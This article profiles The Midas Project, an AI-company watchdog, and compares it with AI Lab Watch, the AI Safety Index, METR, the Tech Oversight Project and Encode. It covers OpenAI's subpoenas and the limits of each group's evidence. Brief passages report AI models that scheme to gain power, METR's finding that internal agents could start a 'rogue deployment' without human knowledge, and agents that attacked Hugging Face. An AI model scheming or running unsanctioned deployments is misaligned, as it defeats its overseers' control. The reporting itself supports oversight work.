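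A judge had allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's attempt to buy the company and his past plans for it. In August the judge said the court was reconsidering that decision after seeing the scope of the evidence OpenAI was trying to obtain. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was hard to see how the funding of these nonprofits was relevant to the case, and that either answering the subpoenas or fighting them would be expensive. He said OpenAI could have offered to pay the nonprofits' legal fees if it wanted to demonstrate good faith.

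Johnston called the demands an attempt to silence critics or bury them in paperwork while state officials were deciding whether to approve the restructuring. The timing and breadth of the subpoenas make this believable but do not prove what OpenAI intended. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered similar cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way, suggested that OpenAI might instead have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Thezvi replied that this excuse would have been easier to accept if Kwon had apologised instead of defending the demands. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised his employer, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by commenting.

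OpenAI seems not to have got most of what it wanted from The Midas Project. Johnston found a lawyer, learned that he did not have to produce everything, and by October had avoided handing over the full set of documents. That month Kwon wrote, in a reply to Encode, that discovery was closed. Both subpoenas were part of the same lawsuit, so OpenAI had probably lost its chance to press Johnston for more.

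The episode still made it harder for the group to get insurance. When Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, every insurer he approached turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. Only Johnston has described these refusals, but an insurer would have reason to avoid a tiny organisation that accuses very rich companies of breaking the law. Without insurance, the group would have to pay for its own defence if a company sued it over an investigation, and one serious lawsuit could cost more than it had ever raised in a year.

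The subpoenas also supported what Johnston had said about nervous funders, since OpenAI had asked for the name of every donor. But they have not deterred every funder. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed grants of at least $840,000 to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, another nonprofit that OpenAI had subpoenaed.

### How open is the group about itself?

When Johnston announced The Midas Project in June 2024, long before OpenAI asked about its people and money, a commenter asked why its website did not say who worked there or who funded it. Johnston replied that he had posted the announcement under his own name, and that a nonprofit's public filings would eventually show its finances and leadership. He said campaigning organisations often have no team page, and that he wanted to protect individual contributors because the work could make powerful enemies. He was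 open to adding a leadership page once there was more of a leadership team.

The commenter replied that Johnston's examples were large, established organisations, while a new one has to earn trust, and that anyone hostile could find the people involved with a minute's searching. The subpoenas showed that Johnston was right that the work would attract a powerful opponent, but also that keeping his details off the website did not stop OpenAI from finding his home. Privacy probably protects volunteers and small donors more, because their names are harder to find.

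His point about public filings was weaker, because they reveal less than he implied. A charity that took in no more than $75,000 in its first tax year can file a short electronic notice, Form 990-N, instead of a full return. Johnston's "less than $75,000" matches this limit, so he may have been quoting the threshold. The notice names one principal officer and contains no accounts or list of directors. A full return contains both, but the public version does not have to name donors.

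The complaint came up again in 2026, when a reader of the Acutus investigation asked who was behind Model Republic and who paid for it. By then the group had published its charity status, tax number and rule on corporate money. Johnston had also disclosed the Tallinn grant and his early finances on Manifund. These disclosures were more detailed than many small charities offer, but a reader would have to know to look there.

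The Midas Project asks companies to open their decisions to outsiders, so it should expect questions about its own. It has good reason to keep the names of volunteers and small donors private, especially after OpenAI demanded a list of them. The same reason doesn't apply to its directors, yearly income or institutional grants, which it could publish on its website without exposing small donors.

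## How does it differ from other groups that watch AI companies?

When Johnston started The Midas Project, he thought other AI activists weren't trying to get the least responsible companies to do what their competitors already did. In the launch announcement, he divided these activists into those who dismissed company safety policies as "mere industry safety washing", or public relations, and those who demanded a worldwide halt to AI development. He considered much of their work valuable and took part in it as a PauseAI volunteer.

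Johnston believed activists could stop a technology. He thought their success against genetically modified crops and nuclear power had gone much further than was good for society. He considered AI dangerous enough to justify the pressure, though he added that history would have to judge. His concern about going too far may help explain his modest demands, since a company can publish a testing policy and still sell its product.

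In the fundraising appeal later that year, The Midas Project said that almost nobody was running corporate campaigns about catastrophic risks from AI. Johnston named two groups that ran similar campaigns. Accountable Tech's were about nearer-term harms, and it had worked with him against political deepfakes. He thought the other group, Control AI, was making strategic mistakes that were "pointing corporate incentives the wrong way", but he did not say what they were, so the criticism is hard to assess. Control AI mainly wants governments to forbid the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), so it has less reason to reward a company for catching up with its rivals.

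Since then The Midas Project has done less campaigning and more documenting than Johnston planned, so it is now most similar to groups that collect evidence about AI companies or use it to shape laws.

### Grading companies from outside

AI Lab Watch was the most similar to The Midas Project in scale. Zach Stein-Perlman launched it alone, without funding or any affiliation. Stein-Perlman listed actions that AI companies should take for safety and scored the companies against this high standard, using public information. The best company earned 70% for publishing safety research and helping outside researchers. But no company earned more than 8% for preparing for models that scheme, meaning they pretend to share their developers' aims in order to gain power, and none earned more than 5% for preparing to protect its models from the world's most capable hackers.

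Stein-Perlman weighted the criteria largely by personal judgement and trusted the words more than the numbers. In AI Lab Watch's *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman called the scorecard mostly a collection of information. A reader asked why the website was then so full of numbers. Johnston gave a similar warning about his Seoul Tracker grades. The same question applies to him, because people remember a grade more easily than the evidence for it.

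Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reuses the site's record of the companies' safety research and adds newer papers.

The Index is a much larger operation. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

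The institute also sent each company 35 questions about matters that companies seldom disclose, and five of the nine replied. Answering the survey counts toward the grade as one of the 37 headings. This is a sensible way to get information, but it means the grade partly measures a company's willingness to talk to the institute. Another heading covers whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, a position that a company with excellent testing could still reject.

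The institute acknowledges the more serious problem that it cannot verify what companies say and has to assume their official reports are true. It also has trouble telling a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. The Midas Project has the same difficulty with public documents, but it usually makes narrower claims, such as that a company promised to publish something and did not.

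The two groups also present their work differently. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that reproduces part of an IEEE Spectrum article, quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, saying the purpose of the first edition was "not to shame anybody". Johnston founded his group on the idea that public embarrassment works. But an F in a widely reported table is embarrassing whatever its purpose, so the two groups may differ less in practice.

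### What METR gets to see

METR's evaluations focus on whether developers might lose control of their AI systems. It has access that the graders lack. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers. The companies also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored AI.

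METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' defences. An outsider would have struggled to reach that conclusion from published documents.

The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR calls an improvement on some earlier arrangements. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under a non-disclosure agreement, and later said that nobody should consider those models audited.

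The companies still had a good deal of protection in 2026. Any of them could withdraw before approving the use of its private information, without the public knowing. They could also remove private details, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, whereas the Index and the Seoul Tracker are designed to compare them. METR says that it depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions.

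Even so, METR does criticise companies that give it access. METR (2026) reviewed a section of a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

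This is more useful than a simple accusation. A critic who finds a bad argument in a safety report often cannot tell whether the model is dangerous or the company explained itself badly. METR had enough evidence to judge both the model's safety and the company's explanation.

METR says it has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers (those building the most advanced models). That is stricter than The Midas Project's rule on gifts. But METR uses a significant amount of free computing on the companies' models, which The Midas Project doesn't need.

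METR remains active. Its latest listed work includes an October 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and a brief investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Working through lawmakers

The Tech Oversight Project, which co-released The OpenAI Files, is confrontational, like The Midas Project. Its *About Us* page advertises "aggressive media tactics" and describes a "David versus Goliath fight" against large technology firms. AI is only one of its subjects, alongside monopoly, privacy and children's safety online, and its main targets have been Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon. It publishes polls and quick responses to the news, and it wants lawmakers to act. In December 2025 it applauded New York's RAISE Act, which requires frontier AI companies to be open about safety.

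Encode focuses more on legislation. A California State Assembly analysis lists it as a sponsor of SB 53, the law The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of violating. Encode says it also helped pass the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, which requires outside audits of frontier companies' safety practices. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, sits on the Index's panel of experts, so these groups overlap somewhat.

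Encode needs to be able to talk to AI companies, though it doesn't need access to their models. Encode's *Our values and priorities* lists employees of AI companies among the people the group consults. When OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's general counsel, Revanur had to decide how hard to push back against a company that she would have to negotiate with for years, according to Qureshi, who interviewed her in May 2026. Johnston had less to lose, since he was not helping to draft a bill that OpenAI might oppose.

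| Group | Evidence | What it publishes | Whom it tries to move | Needs companies' cooperation? | Recent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | Company documents, press reports, insiders | Trackers, allegations, investigations | Companies, the public, regulators | No | SB 53 allegation, September 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch | Public information | Scorecard, blog posts | Companies | No | Unmaintained since September 2025 |
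| AI Safety Index | Public information, survey replies | Expert grades twice a year | Companies, policymakers, the public | Only for the survey | Fourth edition, July 2026 |
| METR | Its own tests, private company information | Research, risk assessments | Companies, governments, the public | Yes, for internal models and records | Anthropic assessment, October 2026 |
| Tech Oversight Project | Research, press reports, polls | Reports, press statements | Lawmakers, the public | No | AI statements, January 2026 |
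| Encode | Expert advice, including from company staff | Policy proposals, advocacy | Lawmakers | No, but it negotiates with them | Illinois audit law, 2026 |

Grants give a rough idea of how large these groups are. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $371,000 for AI Lab Watch and $516,000 for Encode in 2025, and $775,000 for METR in 2026, plus up to $1,426,000 in matching funds. Each group's full budget may be larger, and METR has many other donors. Even the smallest of these grants is about twelve times what The Midas Project received from the fund in 2024.

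Activists who want to halt AI development have also done better at getting grants than Johnston did. PauseAI Global got grants of $1,017,000 and $480,000 in 2026, so at least this fund's donors are willing to pay for open opposition to AI companies.

Jaan Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor who paid for The Midas Project's grant, also gave money to AI Lab Watch, Encode, METR and PauseAI Global through the same fund. As far as the grants show, none of these groups depends on him alone, but several groups that watch Anthropic share a donor with a financial interest in it.

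### Did the company keep its promise?

Suppose a company has promised to test whether each new model can help build biological weapons, and to publish the results before release. It then releases a model with a short report in which it says the tests found nothing alarming.

The Midas Project could check whether the company had quietly reworded the promise, whether the report came out in time and whether it covered the right danger. If there was no report, it could say so the same day without asking anyone's permission, and it would have a strong case that the company had broken the promise to publish. But it could not show that the company had skipped the tests unless an employee talked or a document leaked.

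The Index's reviewers could compare the company's report with those of eight other companies to see whether it was unusually vague, and they might learn more from the survey. But if the company had invented its results, the reviewers would probably grade them as if they were real.

METR could ask for the results and the model, repeat some of the tests and judge whether the conclusion followed, but only if the company agreed. Outsiders would have to take some of its findings on trust. METR limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename (METR, 2026). This protects the companies' secrets but leaves fewer people able to catch a mistake.

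Encode and the Tech Oversight Project have no special way of finding out what happened. They can press for laws that require companies to disclose it, but the details of those laws determine who gets the information. According to the Assembly's analysis, amendments to SB 53 exempted risk assessments of models used only inside a company from public disclosure. The company instead sends summaries to the state's emergency services office, which keeps them confidential. If the promise concerned an internal model, The Midas Project could be unable to cite even the absence of a report as evidence, while METR might be able to examine the model itself.

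The amendments also exempted false statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. So a watchdog might use public documents to prove that a company's statement about its testing was false and still not prove a violation. It would also need to know what people at the company believed at the time, and investigators who can demand internal emails are much better placed to find out.

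### Could hostility turn staff against safety?

If hostile campaigns discourage company staff from caring about safety, as Johnston feared, they could also leave him with fewer sources. The OpenAI Files relied partly on former OpenAI employees, and people who feel attacked have less reason to confide in a critic.

The damage could also spread to groups that did nothing hostile. METR thanked company staff for putting substantial effort into its 2026 exercise, and an Anthropic employee first proposed a related project in which METR tested the company's internal defences. If employees came to regard everyone concerned about AI safety as an opponent, METR would get fewer such offers.

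There is little evidence either way. Johnston raised this as a possible harm but did not report that it had happened. Joshua Achiam publicly criticised OpenAI over its subpoenas, which suggests that staff don't automatically side with their employer. But he was objecting to how OpenAI treated its critics, which doesn't mean he agreed with them.

The risk probably depends on the accusation. Employees who wrote a safety policy may welcome an outsider's complaint that their managers ignored it, because it strengthens their position inside the company. They are less likely to welcome a claim that the policy was a sham from the start. Johnston's original plan avoided such claims, and the SB 53 allegations mostly do too. The OpenAI Files, which question the integrity of OpenAI's leaders, carry more risk.

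The best argument for having both kinds of group is that they can make up for each other's weaknesses. METR can find out things that The Midas Project can only guess at, and The Midas Project can say things that METR might leave out to preserve its relationship with a company. Outside criticism could also push companies to let METR in, if refusing made them look as though they were hiding something.

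METR's silent exit option weakens that last incentive, because nobody can criticise a company for a withdrawal they never hear about. METR wants future assessments to set clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public. If companies had to announce at the start that they were taking part, The Midas Project could at least ask why one had dropped out. Compulsory audits like those in the Illinois law would go further, since the auditor would no longer depend on the company's willingness to be examined.
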